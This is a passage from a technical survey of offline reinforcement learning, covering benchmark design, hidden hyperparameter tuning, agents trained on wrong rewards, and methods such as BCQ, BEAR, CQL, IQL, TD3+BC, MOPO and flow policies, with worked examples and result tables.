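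On AntMaze, by contrast, offline learners outscored online SAC. Fu and colleagues write that they expected online SAC to do better in most domains, given the same amount of data, because it can collect on-policy data. But they expected exceptions where an agent struggles to find any reward, as in the mazes and the Adroit tasks. An AntMaze agent that starts without data has to learn to make a four-legged robot walk and then reach the goal by chance before it gets any reward, and online SAC never did. The offline learners had recordings of a robot that already walked well and followed a planner with a map.

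This comparison is unfair because most of the difficulty of AntMaze had been solved before the offline learners started. It still limits the claim that online learning does better. Interaction helps when an agent can find the reward by trial and error, but otherwise a good dataset can help more.

### Benchmarks that followed

Gulcehre and colleagues released RL Unplugged in the same year as D4RL, also to give researchers common datasets and a common test procedure. It includes locomotion and manipulation tasks with difficult visual input, and tasks where the agent sees only part of the state. Fu and colleagues regard its use of data from online training runs as a shortcoming.

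Qin and colleagues introduced NeoRL in 2021 because existing datasets were larger and more exploratory than most real logs. A factory or a trading firm usually runs a cautious policy and may have few records of it. To reflect these conditions, they trained SAC agents, saved copies at low, medium and high skill, and recorded 99, 999 or 9,999 episodes from each. Besides the usual simulated robots, the tasks include stock trading, energy management and the control of an industrial plant. Its successor, NeoRL-2, adds other real-world difficulties, such as delayed effects, outside disturbances and safety limits.

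In OGBench, the agent must learn to reach whatever goal the experimenter names rather than perform one fixed task. The data it learns from was not collected for that goal. OGBench's 85 datasets test how well the agent can combine recordings, complete long tasks and handle random outcomes.

All of these benchmarks depend on simulators, and a policy that works in a simulator may fail on a real robot. Gürtler and colleagues (2023) therefore built a benchmark on real hardware. They recorded three-fingered robots pushing and lifting a cube, and let other researchers submit policies to run on the same kind of robot. The scores measure performance on physical robots and other groups can reproduce them, but every test takes robot time.

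### Tuning as hidden interaction

Offline algorithms have settings such as the learning rate or the strength of the penalty for leaving the data. Researchers commonly train a policy with each of many settings, run all the policies in the simulator, and report the best. Choosing settings this way requires online interaction, even though the training is offline.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, call the number of policies tested this way the online evaluation budget, and argue that it can decide which algorithm looks better. Suppose method A scores 50 with any setting, while method B scores 80 with one setting in five and 30 with the rest. If the researcher tests $b$ policies with randomly chosen settings and keeps the best, method B's expected score is

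$$30 + 50\,(1 - 0.8^b)$$

That is 40 for one policy, 48 for two, 54 for three and 75 for ten. Someone who can test only one policy should choose A, but a paper that reports the best of ten will recommend B.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found the same pattern in NeoRL's published results. The next table gives expected scores on Hopper for behaviour cloning and conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method that lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data. NeoRL had tried three settings for behaviour cloning and 30 for CQL.

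| Policies tested | Behaviour cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,794 | 1,773 |
| 2 | 2,057 | 1,954 |
| 3 | 2,179 | 2,072 |
| 8 | – | 2,391 |
| 30 | – | 2,832 |

Behaviour cloning scored slightly higher than CQL at every testing budget they both reached, although CQL's final score was much higher. CQL needed somewhere between five and eight tests to pass behaviour cloning's best score. Behaviour cloning was also competitive at small budgets on the trading, energy and industrial tasks. A hospital or a factory may be able to test only one policy or none, so the large-budget score is a poor guide to the performance it would get.

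One remedy is to choose the settings from the data alone. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov tried several ways to do this, such as estimating each policy's value from held-out data or preferring policies whose actions stay close to the recorded ones. None was best everywhere, and picking a policy at random sometimes beat them all. Fu and colleagues had proposed tuning on some tasks and reporting scores on others, but Kurenkov and Kolesnikov note that most papers still report scores for the best settings.

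Researchers tune online agents too, and rarely count those extra episodes either. Hidden tuning therefore doesn't necessarily favour online or offline learning in a comparison, but it makes the offline score an unreliable guide to what anyone could achieve with the dataset alone.

### How much tuning is worth

Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) examined these effects on a much larger scale in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU-hours. Some of the datasets come from Minari, a maintained collection that has partly replaced the original D4RL code, and the rest are Atari data that the researchers collected themselves. Half of the datasets have continuous actions and half have discrete ones.

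For a typical pairing of algorithm and dataset, the experimenters tried 200 settings and ran each finished policy for 100 episodes. On a task with 1,000-step episodes, these runs took 20 million simulator steps, 20 times the length of a standard D4RL dataset. The learners never trained on those steps, and the experimenters kept little more than an average score for each policy, but the study still used a lot of interaction to evaluate methods meant to learn without it.

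The study also shows roughly how much tuning on the target task helps. Omi and colleagues took the median of each setting's best values in other environments and tested these medians on 25 environments that were not used to choose them. For six algorithms, they compared these transferred settings with the defaults of a popular software library and with full tuning.

| Settings | Average normalised score |
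|---|---|
| Library defaults | 0.47 |
| Transferred from other environments | 0.70 |
| Tuned on the target environment | 0.93 |

The average leaves out the top and bottom quarters of scores. About half of the improvement needed no testing in the target environment. The other half, roughly a quarter of the final score, came from trying out policies there, which an offline learner supposedly can't do.

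These scores use a different scale from D4RL's, although the formula looks the same. Omi and colleagues define the expert as whatever policy produced the dataset, so a score of 1 means the learner matched the average recorded episode. If the episodes in a HalfCheetah dataset average 4,196 points, a policy with that return scores 1 in their study but 36 out of 100 in D4RL. A score of 0.93 therefore compares an offline learner with the policy that produced its data, not with the best online agent, and the study trained no online agents for comparison.

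### How rankings change with the choice of tasks

Tuning changed the ranking of the algorithms as well as their scores. On 49 datasets where Omi and colleagues could compare their results with those from the original code and recommended settings, IQL overtook BCQ after tuning. In 92% of algorithm and dataset pairs, scores varied more between settings than between random seeds. Running more seeds, the usual way to make an experiment more reliable, does not reduce this larger source of variation.

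On the continuous-action tasks, most of the improvement in score came within the first 25 to 50 settings, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A researcher may therefore find a good policy with each algorithm and still not know which algorithm is better.

The choice of datasets also affects which algorithm comes first. The researchers drew thousands of random subsets from the 57 continuous-action datasets and found the top algorithm in each. It differed from the winner on the full collection in about 25% of subsets of 10 datasets and about 15% of subsets of 20. They also searched for subsets that favoured particular algorithms, and with only 10 to 12 datasets they could put any of three quite different methods clearly first: BCQ, the Decision Transformer (which predicts actions from a desired return), or an imitation method that predicts short sequences of actions. The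 experiments that introduced the Decision Transformer used a continuous-action benchmark of about that size.

Algorithm rankings also carried over poorly between sources of data. Omi and colleagues grouped the datasets by source (a person, a script, a trained agent, an imitator or a mixture) and measured how well the rankings agreed between groups, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). The average agreement was about 0.17, compared with about 0.26 when the datasets were split at random into groups of the same sizes. An algorithm that leads on data from trained agents, which dominate the Gym-MuJoCo part of D4RL, may do much worse on data from people.

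An offline learning score of 60 on this benchmark reflects one algorithm, one amount of tuning and one selection of datasets. A difference of a few points between offline methods is weak evidence that one is better. The gaps of 50 points or more between offline and online SAC on HalfCheetah are much too large for these choices to explain, at least when the data come from weak or middling policies.

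### Good policies from useless rewards

A high score would seem to show that an offline learner made good use of the rewards in its dataset. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this by replacing the rewards in D4RL datasets. In one version every reward was zero, and in another it was the average reward of the whole dataset. They then trained offline agents as usual and scored them with the true reward. These are the returns for AWR:

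| Dataset | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Maze2D, medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

On HalfCheetah, removing all information about the task lowered the agent's return by about 5%. AWR can still do well because it imitates the actions in its data, weighting each by $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is how much better than usual the action appears to be and $\beta$ is a constant. If all rewards are zero, no action looks better than any other, so $A = 0$ and every weight is 1. AWR then becomes behaviour cloning, which does fairly well when the data come from a half-competent runner.

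Imitating the recorded data isn't enough in the maze, because the ball in the recordings travels to random places and only the reward identifies the intended goal. Shin and colleagues conclude that varied data and multi-task data are suitable for testing whether a method uses rewards, but expert data aren't.

The constant reward slightly beat the true one on Hopper, probably not by chance. Hopper's reward formula includes one point for every step the robot stays upright, and an episode ends when it falls, so a constant positive reward also favours staying up. HalfCheetah's episodes all last 1,000 steps, so a constant reward there gives every behaviour the same total.

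### The survival instinct

Imitation can't explain agents that do much better than their data after training on a wrong reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) reports many such cases. Its experiments used zero rewards, random rewards, and the true reward with its sign reversed, which penalises Hopper for moving forwards. The next table shows how many steps Hopper lasted before falling, out of a possible 1,000. ATAC is a strongly pessimistic offline algorithm.

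| Dataset and method | Recorded episodes | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium, ATAC | 457 | 808 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Hopper medium, CQL | 457 | 851 | 595 | 447 | 962 |
| Walker2d medium, ATAC | 840 | 977 | 1,000 | 998 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d medium, CQL | 840 | 991 | 105 | 87 | 322 |

With ATAC, the robot stayed upright longer when trained on useless or harmful rewards than on the correct ones. Time upright and score are different measures, but they are almost proportional in the Hopper medium data, where ATAC generally scored well with all three wrong rewards.

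Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with a bias in the data. A pessimistic learner tries to remain among familiar states for as long as possible, which they call a survival instinct. Formally, they prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi\ V^\pi_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to never leaving the data}$$

where $V^\pi_{\tilde r}$ is the expected return under whatever reward $\tilde r$ the dataset contains, right or wrong. If every policy that obeys the constraint is good, the reward hardly matters.

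An offline agent can learn to stay upright even when the reward is reversed. Suppose the agent receives −1 for each step it stays upright, falling ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.99. Staying up forever is then worth −100, while falling after ten steps is worth about −9.6. An online agent would try falling, find that it gives a higher return, and learn to fall. Now suppose that an offline dataset contains no falls and that a pessimistic learner values anything unfamiliar at −200. It values falling after ten steps at about −190, which is worse than −100, so it stays up.

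The bias comes from how people collect the data. Hopper's episodes stop when the robot falls, so long recordings tend to be good. In many other tasks, people stop a recording when something goes wrong. Wrong rewards do harm where this bias is absent. HalfCheetah's episodes never end early, and on most of its datasets, agents trained with wrong rewards at best matched the behaviour policy or its clone. Wrong rewards also did worse than true ones on the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d, because those datasets contain several ways of staying up, only some of which are fast.

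Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the transitions in which Hopper or Walker2d falls, which qualifies the result in two ways. They did this because an agent could otherwise stay within the data by falling, but the deletion gave the agents a strong hint about what to avoid. It also made CQL unstable. On Walker2d medium without the falls, CQL lasted only 130 steps even with the true reward, so its collapse in the table can't be attributed to the wrong rewards alone.

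Li and colleagues also used the true reward for tuning, though the agents never trained on it. For each dataset and each wrong reward, they tested up to four settings in the simulator and kept the one with the highest true score. They then retrained with ten new random seeds, which limits the benefit of picking a setting that scored well by luck. Retraining exposed one such pick, in which a method given random rewards on the Hopper medium-expert data averaged 101 during tuning but 59 in the final runs.

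Neither point explains why ATAC does so well with all three wrong rewards. The practical consequence is that a good score on Hopper may come from the choice of data and a habit of caution, with little help from the reward. Li and colleagues suggest training every offline method on wrong rewards as well, and measuring a dataset's bias as

$$\frac{J^*}{\max(J^* - J_{\text{wrong}},\ 0)}$$

Here $J^*$ is the best achievable return and $J_{\text{wrong}}$ is the lowest of the three returns from wrong rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst wrong-reward agent gets 90, the bias is 10. If that agent gets 20, the bias is only 1.25, so a high score on the dataset is better evidence that the learner used the reward.

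This complicates any comparison with online learning on ground-truth reward. An online agent depends on the reward to distinguish good behaviour from bad, while an offline agent can infer much of this from which behaviour is missing from its dataset. The two may therefore earn similar scores on tasks such as Hopper for very different reasons.

### When no simulator can supply the score

Everything so far relies on going back to a simulator that can compute the result of any action. Medical records don't come with one, but the ICU-Sepsis benchmark tries to build one from intensive-care records. It has 713 patient states and 25 possible treatments, and it estimates what a treatment does from how often patients moved to each next state. A policy earns 1 if the patient survives and 0 if the patient dies, so its value is a survival rate.

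Only 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations of patient state and treatment appear more than 20 times in the records used to build ICU-Sepsis. The other 87% are rare or absent, so ICU-Sepsis has to assume their outcomes. By default, it assumes that a rare treatment works as well as the average of the common ones in the same state. Its software also offers a harsher rule, under which every rare treatment leads to the patient's death.

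*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) shows how much survival rates depend on the choice of rule. A policy that picks treatments at random has a survival rate of 78% under the averaging rule, about the same as the doctors, and 1% under the harsher rule. The survival rate of the doctors' estimated policy falls from 78% to 42%.

Running an agent in the Hopper simulator shows whether it has overestimated the value of a movement missing from its training data. A benchmark based on hospital data may not catch the same mistake, because it may also have no data on the treatment the agent overestimates, in which case the score relies on a guess.

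Alif and colleagues propose reporting a range instead of a single score. The harsher rule gives a lower limit because no outcome is worse than death. The averaging rule gives an upper limit if rare treatments are no better than the common treatments they replace. One policy certainly beats another only if its lower limit is above the other's upper limit.

Suppose two common treatments have survival rates of 80% and 70%, and doctors rarely use a third. A policy that always gives the better common treatment has a survival rate of 80% under either rule. A policy that gives the third treatment half the time and the better common one otherwise has a rate between 40% and 77.5%, depending on the rule. The cautious policy does better as long as the third treatment has no hidden benefit. If the third treatment saved everyone, the mixed policy would have a survival rate of 90%.

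Nobody can check from the records whether a rare treatment has a hidden benefit. Among ICU-Sepsis comparisons where at least one policy uses rare treatments, only 6.6% have a certain winner without assuming that these treatments have no hidden benefit. With that assumption, the share rises to 46%, but half of the added results would become uncertain if rare treatments had even 9% of their largest possible benefit.

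Alif and colleagues also tested their method on a sepsis simulation where they knew the correct answers. When the benchmark had exact probabilities for the common treatments, none of the 152,237 comparisons it classed as certain was wrong. When it had to estimate those probabilities from simulated records, about one in ten was wrong, mostly in comparisons between policies that used only common treatments. The researchers tried to allow for this error with statistically guaranteed limits, but with 2,000 to 10,000 patient records the resulting ranges covered almost every possible value and couldn't separate any two policies.

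## Methods that keep the policy close to the data

If agents fail because they choose actions outside the dataset, preventing those choices should restore their performance. Offline algorithms that do this therefore also test this explanation. The test is imperfect because an agent that stays near the data partly imitates it, and imitation alone does well on good data. The most useful results are those where a method succeeds and behaviour cloning fails, and those that directly compare predicted values with the returns agents earn.

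### How BCQ chooses an action

In BCQ, Fujimoto and colleagues use a variational autoencoder to generate actions that resemble those in the data. The autoencoder is a pair of networks trained on the recorded states and actions. The encoder compresses each action into a few random numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the action from the state and those numbers. After training, the decoder can turn a state and fresh random numbers into an action that the behaviour policy might have taken in that state.

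To act, the agent goes through three steps:

1. The decoder generates ten candidate actions for the current state.
2. Another network shifts each candidate by a small amount, up to a fixed limit, in a direction that should raise its estimated value.
3. A Q-network scores the shifted candidates, and the agent takes the best one.

With one candidate and no shift, this is roughly behaviour cloning. With unlimited candidates and shifts, it approaches ordinary Q-learning.

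BCQ trains two Q-networks, and both learn from the same target. It generates ten shifted candidates $a_i$ for the next state and computes

$$r + \gamma \max_i \Big[0.75\,\min_{j} Q_j(s',a_i) + 0.25\,\max_{j} Q_j(s',a_i)\Big]$$

Suppose the two networks value one candidate at 10 and 4, and another at 6 and 5.8. The first has the higher plain average (7 against 5.9), but the second has the higher weighted value (5.85 against 5.5), so the target uses the second. Two networks tend to disagree most where they have little data, so this rule steers the agent away from unfamiliar situations.

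BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behaviour policy on all four kinds of dataset in the 2019 experiments, and it used the same settings for each. Its value estimates also stayed stable, unlike those of DDPG and DQN.

The experiment with noisy demonstrations gives the best evidence for the mechanism, because BCQ succeeded where DDPG and behaviour cloning both failed. Fujimoto and colleagues also tested BCQ's generative model without a Q-function to choose among its actions, and it did worse than the full method. Neither staying close to the data nor learning from the reward was enough alone, but combining them worked.

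With slightly different settings, BCQ's value estimates sometimes became unstable on HalfCheetah after 750,000 or more updates in the concurrent experiment. Fujimoto and colleagues suspect that the generative model had started to produce actions unlike those in the data, which would fit their explanation. The agent still performed well, which they attribute to the part of BCQ that resembles behaviour cloning. This agrees with the later Atari results, where BCQ looked more like robust imitation than reinforcement learning.

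### Which actions count as close

Kumar and colleagues found that BCQ often did about as well as behaviour cloning on data from a half-trained agent, and did poorly on data from a random agent. They argue that BCQ keeps the learned policy too close to how often the behaviour policy took each action, when the learned policy only needs to choose actions that the behaviour policy sometimes took.

Suppose a behaviour policy chooses evenly among ten actions, one worth 10 points and the others worth nothing. A policy that copies those frequencies averages 1 point. But the dataset has examples of all ten actions, so a learner could safely take the best one every time and earn 10.

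BEAR, their alternative, allows any policy in the set

$$\Pi_\epsilon = \{\pi : \pi(a|s) = 0 \ \text{ whenever } \ \beta(a|s) < \epsilon\}$$

where $\beta$ is the behaviour policy. The learner must avoid actions that the behaviour policy almost never took, but it can use the remaining actions as often as it likes. Statisticians call the set of possible actions under a policy its support, so this is a support constraint.

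Since $\beta$ is usually unknown, BEAR compares a few actions $x$ from the new policy with a few actions $y$ from a model of the data, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)} + \overline{k(y,y')}$$

The function $k$ is high for similar actions, and the bars denote averages over pairs. The discrepancy is near zero when the two groups of actions overlap and grows as they move apart. With four or five samples, it mostly reflects whether the new actions fall in the same region as the old ones, and responds little to their exact frequencies. BEAR raises the policy's estimated value while keeping the discrepancy below a small threshold.

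BEAR beat both BCQ and unmodified TD3 on data from half-trained agents, and it was the only method tested that learned well from both random and near-optimal data. Kumar and colleagues also tried replacing the discrepancy with KL divergence, a standard measure that depends on action frequencies. This version did worse on the half-trained agents' data even after careful tuning, which suggests that choosing unsupported actions is more harmful than choosing supported ones at unusual frequencies.

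The approximation is a weak point. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the support for using sampled discrepancy as a support constraint is mostly empirical, and reports unstable value estimates with BEAR on some narrow datasets. It also argues that the constraint stops the Q-function from learning to generalise beyond the recorded actions, which limits how good the policy can become.

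### Correcting the values instead of the policy

Another approach leaves the policy free and makes unseen actions look unattractive. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do this with CQL, which adds a penalty to the usual training loss. *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a compact form:

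$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a) - \text{target})^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\Big)$$

The first part is ordinary Q-learning. The second part lowers the values of actions the current policy would choose and raises the values of recorded actions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of this second part.

For example, suppose a state has one recorded action with a target of 5 and one unseen action that the network wrongly values at 8, and let $\alpha$ be 1. The policy at first prefers the unseen action, so training lowers its value, and there is no recorded target to counteract this. Training also raises the recorded action's value, but the squared error stops it at 6. Once the unseen action's value has fallen far enough, the policy switches to the recorded action. The two halves of the penalty then cancel, and the recorded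 action's value returns to 5. Levine and colleagues describe the recorded actions as "anchored" by the ordinary part of the loss, which is why the penalty mostly affects the other actions.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, if $\alpha$ is large enough, the policy's estimated value is no higher than its true value. The proof covers value functions represented by tables, linear functions and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general. They also test this by comparing estimated values with actual discounted returns on three Hopper datasets. Positive numbers below are overestimates.

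| Hopper dataset | CQL | BEAR | Lowest of 2 Q-networks | Lowest of 20 Q-networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | −7 | 4 | 26 trillion | 885,000 |
| Medium-replay | −11 | 1,399 | 15 million | 2,470 |
| Medium-expert | −43 | 66 | 3.7 million | 24,050 |

This strongly supports the explanation of exploding values. Restricting or penalising unsupported actions reduced errors from millions or trillions to much closer to the real scale of the task. Taking the lower of two estimates, which had been enough for TD3 on varied data from DDPG, was far from enough here.

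CQL also scored well, which accurate values alone don't guarantee. On the D4RL datasets that mix random and expert episodes, it scored 92.5 on HalfCheetah, 91.1 on Walker2d and 110.5 on Hopper, while BEAR scored 24.6, 1.9 and 10.1. Behaviour cloning did no better than BEAR on any of the three. Kumar and colleagues point out that BEAR and similar methods need a model of the behaviour policy, which is hard to fit when several very different policies produced the data, whereas CQL works without one.

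"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" trained CQL for Atari games on 1% of the data from an online DQN's training run. CQL scored 14,012 on Q\*bert, compared with 384 for QR-DQN, the better of the two standard methods. With 10% of the data, CQL still led on Q\*bert, but a standard method beat it on Seaquest and on Asterix. So CQL's pessimism seems to matter most when data are scarce.

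In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) avoid the problem with implicit Q-learning, or IQL, which trains the Q-function without ever evaluating an unseen action. A learner restricted to recorded actions normally estimates their average value, as SARSA does, but IQL has to estimate the value of the best one.

IQL gets close to the best with a lopsided form of regression. Ordinary regression penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, which yields the average. IQL uses

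$$L_\tau(u) = \begin{cases} \tau\, u^2 & \text{if } u \ge 0 \\ (1-\tau)\, u^2 & \text{if } u < 0 \end{cases}$$

where $u$ is the recorded action's Q-value minus the estimate. If $\tau$ is 0.9, an estimate that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is equally too high, so training pushes the estimate up towards the better actions. The solution is an expectile, and $\tau$ controls where it falls between the average and the maximum.

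If the dataset contains two actions for a state, worth 10 and 0, the state's estimated value depends on $\tau$ and on how often the action worth 10 appears.

| $\tau$ | Good action in half of the records | Good action in a tenth of the records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 7.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 9.2 |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a setting of 0.7 as a balance between using the best recorded actions and resisting noise. This setting recovers most of the value of a common good action but only a fifth of the value of a rare one. A setting near 1 would recover both, but in a small dataset the highest estimate may be high in large part because of error.

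IQL stores this estimate in a separate network $V(s)$ and then trains the Q-function towards $r + \gamma V(s')$ with ordinary regression. The regression averages over random outcomes, so the Q-function's estimates are optimistic only about the choice of action. If IQL applied the asymmetric loss directly to the targets, it would overvalue an action that happened to lead to a good state once.

After learning its values, IQL extracts a policy with AWR, so its final step is also a form of weighted imitation. Kostrikov and colleagues report that methods which only evaluate the behaviour policy do well on D4RL's running robots but very poorly on mazes that require combining parts of different recordings, whereas IQL does well on both. This suggests that IQL does more than imitate the data.

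### Adding one term to TD3

Comparing whole algorithms can mislead because they usually differ in many details. CQL, for instance, not only adds a penalty but also changes the network's size, the policy's learning rate and how the policy picks actions in the final test. When *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* removed such changes, CQL's scores dropped sharply on many datasets, so its success can't be credited to the penalty alone.

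The same paper provides a cleaner test. It takes TD3, which normally trains its policy to maximise $Q(s,\pi(s))$, and adds a behaviour cloning term:

$$\pi = \arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s) - a)^2\big]$$

The new term penalises the policy for moving away from the recorded action $a$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the method, TD3+BC, for teaching because this one line contains the basic trade-off of offline learning.

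The weight $\lambda$ is 2.5 divided by the average size of the Q-values. For example, if a single motor command ranges from −1 to 1, its recorded value is 0, and the Q-values average 100 and rise by 20 for each unit of the command, then $\lambda = 0.025$ and the policy maximises $0.5\pi - \pi^2$. The best command is 0.25. Without the $-\pi^2$ term, the policy would choose 1, however little data supported that. If all rewards were ten times larger, $\lambda$ would be ten times smaller, so the best command would still be 0.25.

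The only other change is to rescale each number in the state to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which helped a little. Without the imitation term, TD3 did poorly on almost everything except some of the random datasets. Removing the Q-function's influence also lowered performance. Changing the weight to favor imitation either more or less hurt performance on some datasets.

This experiment shows that staying close to the data causes the improvement, since almost nothing else changed. It doesn't show exactly how, because the added term both keeps the policy away from actions with false value estimates and trains it to imitate good behavior, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

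### Penalties inside a learned simulator

The same idea applies to agents that learn a model of the environment and train on imagined experience. Prudencio and colleagues describe a family of methods that train several models and penalise actions on which they conflict. MOPO, which Yu, Thomas and colleagues published in 2020, is a well-known method that penalises model uncertainty. It trains a group of networks to predict the next state and the reward, and each network also estimates how uncertain its prediction is. The agent then trains on the modified reward

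$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward and $u$ is the largest uncertainty that any of the networks reports. Because small errors add up over a long imagined episode, MOPO starts from recorded states and imagines only a few steps at a time.

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims et al., 2024) reports that the performance of existing methods collapsed when the environment's true rules replaced the learned model. Performance should have improved under the usual explanation, which is that these methods fail when their models are wrong and that the penalty helps by keeping the agent where the models are right.

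They trace the collapse to the short imagined episodes. Suppose each episode lasts two steps, and some state can be reached from the data only at the end of the second. That state appears in training as a next state, so the agent uses its estimated value in a target. But no imagined step begins there, so training never corrects the estimate. If the estimate is too high, the error spreads back through the targets, just as it does with an unseen action. With a learned model, the uncertainty penalty incidentally steers the agent away from many of these states. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so there is no penalty and the overestimates spread unchecked.

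As a remedy, Sims and colleagues propose training many Q-networks and using low estimates where they disagree. Their result supports the general explanation that bootstrapping from values that training never corrects causes the damage, but it undermines the specific explanation of why MOPO works. It is also a reason for caution about treating a remedy's success as evidence for the explanation behind it, since MOPO's penalty improved performance largely for a reason its designers hadn't intended.

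### Scores by type of dataset

*A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* tested CQL, TD3+BC and behaviour cloning with the same evaluation procedure on 15 D4RL datasets. The table shows its scores averaged over HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Behaviour cloning is a rough stand-in for the behaviour policy. The online reference score is 100 by definition.

| Dataset type | Behaviour cloning | CQL | TD3+BC | Online reference |
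|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4 | 12 | 8 | 100 |
| Medium | 26 | 46 | 74 | 100 |
| Medium-replay | 21 | 29 | 33 | 100 |
| Medium-expert | 56 | 69 | 104 | 100 |
| Expert | 91 | 99 | 108 | 100 |

TD3+BC scores above the online reference on the last two dataset types, both of which contain many expert episodes. There it recovers, and slightly improves on, behaviour that an online agent had already discovered. On the other types, which lack expert episodes, it improves on imitation but usually remains far below the reference.

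Results differ greatly between robots, which the averages don't show. On the medium data with Hopper, TD3+BC scored 99.5 and behaviour cloning scored 30.0, so an offline method can sometimes reach the level of online SAC from mediocre data. With HalfCheetah, TD3+BC scored only 42.8, compared with 36.6 for behaviour cloning.

The CQL figures are also lower than those in CQL's own paper, which average 61 on medium data and 91 on medium-expert data. The minimalist paper couldn't reproduce the published scores even with code released by CQL's designers. The ranking of the two methods is therefore less certain than it appears in the table, but neither set of CQL scores approaches 100 on the random, medium or medium-replay data.

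An average score can also hide how unreliable a policy is. After training, the researchers ran each policy for ten episodes and compared its worst score with its average. Policies trained online with TD3 performed consistently across episodes. All the offline methods produced policies that sometimes did very badly, and their scores also swung between evaluations near the end of training. TD3+BC always takes the same action in the same state, so randomness in its choice of actions can't be the cause. The researchers suggest that small differences lead the agent into states that the dataset doesn't cover. Users who can't test a policy before deploying it can't reject one that happens to perform badly.

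### Flow and diffusion policies

Many earlier methods give the policy a simple form, such as a bell curve around one preferred action, which fits poorly when the data contain several good options. If half of the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a bell curve fitted to both groups will centre on the obstacle.

Newer methods use the kinds of models found in image generators, which can represent several separate options. A diffusion policy turns random noise into an action through many small corrections. A flow policy learns a velocity that moves the noise to an action. Both take several steps to produce one action, so some recent methods compress these into a single step.

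*CoDrift* (Ni, Mei and Xu, 2026) keeps the policy close to the data with a set of forces on each action it generates. One pulls the action towards the recorded action for that state and pushes it away from other generated actions, so that they don't all become identical. Another makes the overall mix of generated actions match the mix in a batch of data. The last pushes the action in the direction that raises its Q-value. For example, the network trains towards 0.4 when the generated command is 0.2, the data forces add 0.3 and the Q-value force subtracts 0.1. CoDrift makes the same trade-off as TD3+BC, but its policy can represent a wider range of behaviour.

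Ni and colleagues compared 12 methods on 73 tasks from OGBench and D4RL. ReBRAC is a later method related to TD3+BC and uses a simple policy, while FQL is a flow method from 2025. The scores below are success rates out of 100, except those on Adroit, which are normalised.

| Tasks | Behaviour cloning | IQL | ReBRAC | FQL | CoDrift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGBench, one cube | 5 | 83 | 91 | 96 | 92 |
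| OGBench, two cubes | 2 | 7 | 12 | 29 | 49 |
| OGBench, large ant maze | 11 | 53 | 81 | 79 | 84 |
| OGBench, giant ant maze | 0 | 4 | 26 | 9 | 46 |
| OGBench, medium humanoid maze | 2 | 33 | 22 | 58 | 83 |
| OGBench, large humanoid maze | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 15 |
| OGBench, 3×3 puzzle | 2 | 9 | 21 | 30 | 82 |
| OGBench, 4×4 puzzle | 0 | 7 | 14 | 17 | 22 |
| D4RL AntMaze | 17 | 57 | 78 | 84 | 73 |
| D4RL Adroit | 48 | 53 | 59 | 52 | 50 |

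Offline learning has nearly solved the one-cube task and does well on most of the ant mazes, including D4RL's, where online SAC scored zero. FQL averages 84 on the six D4RL mazes, a substantial improvement over CQL's average of about 51, although the two papers used different versions of the datasets.

On other tasks, offline agents remain far below the maximum. The best success rate was 15% on the large humanoid maze and 29% on the 4×4 puzzle, where an earlier diffusion method called IDQL did best. CoDrift averaged 46% on the giant ant maze, but with a standard deviation of 22 points between training runs, so its typical performance there is uncertain.

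On the Adroit robot-hand tasks, none of the newer diffusion or flow policies beat ReBRAC's simple policy, and even ReBRAC scored only 11 points above behaviour cloning. A more flexible policy can represent the data better, but that doesn't help much if the data contain little information about how to improve.

A flexible policy isn't enough for good performance on the other tasks either. In Ni and colleagues' comparison, FAWAC, which combines a flow policy with weighted imitation similar to AWR, had the second-worst average rank, ahead of only behaviour cloning. This fits Park and colleagues' earlier finding that weighted imitation often makes poor use of a good Q-function.

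Ni and colleagues ran only CoDrift and took the other scores from earlier papers, so differences of a few points mean little. They didn't report the best-scoring checkpoint from training, which removes one common source of inflated scores. The increase from 30% to 82% on the 3×3 puzzle is too large to attribute to differences in how the scores were obtained.

### The cost of caution

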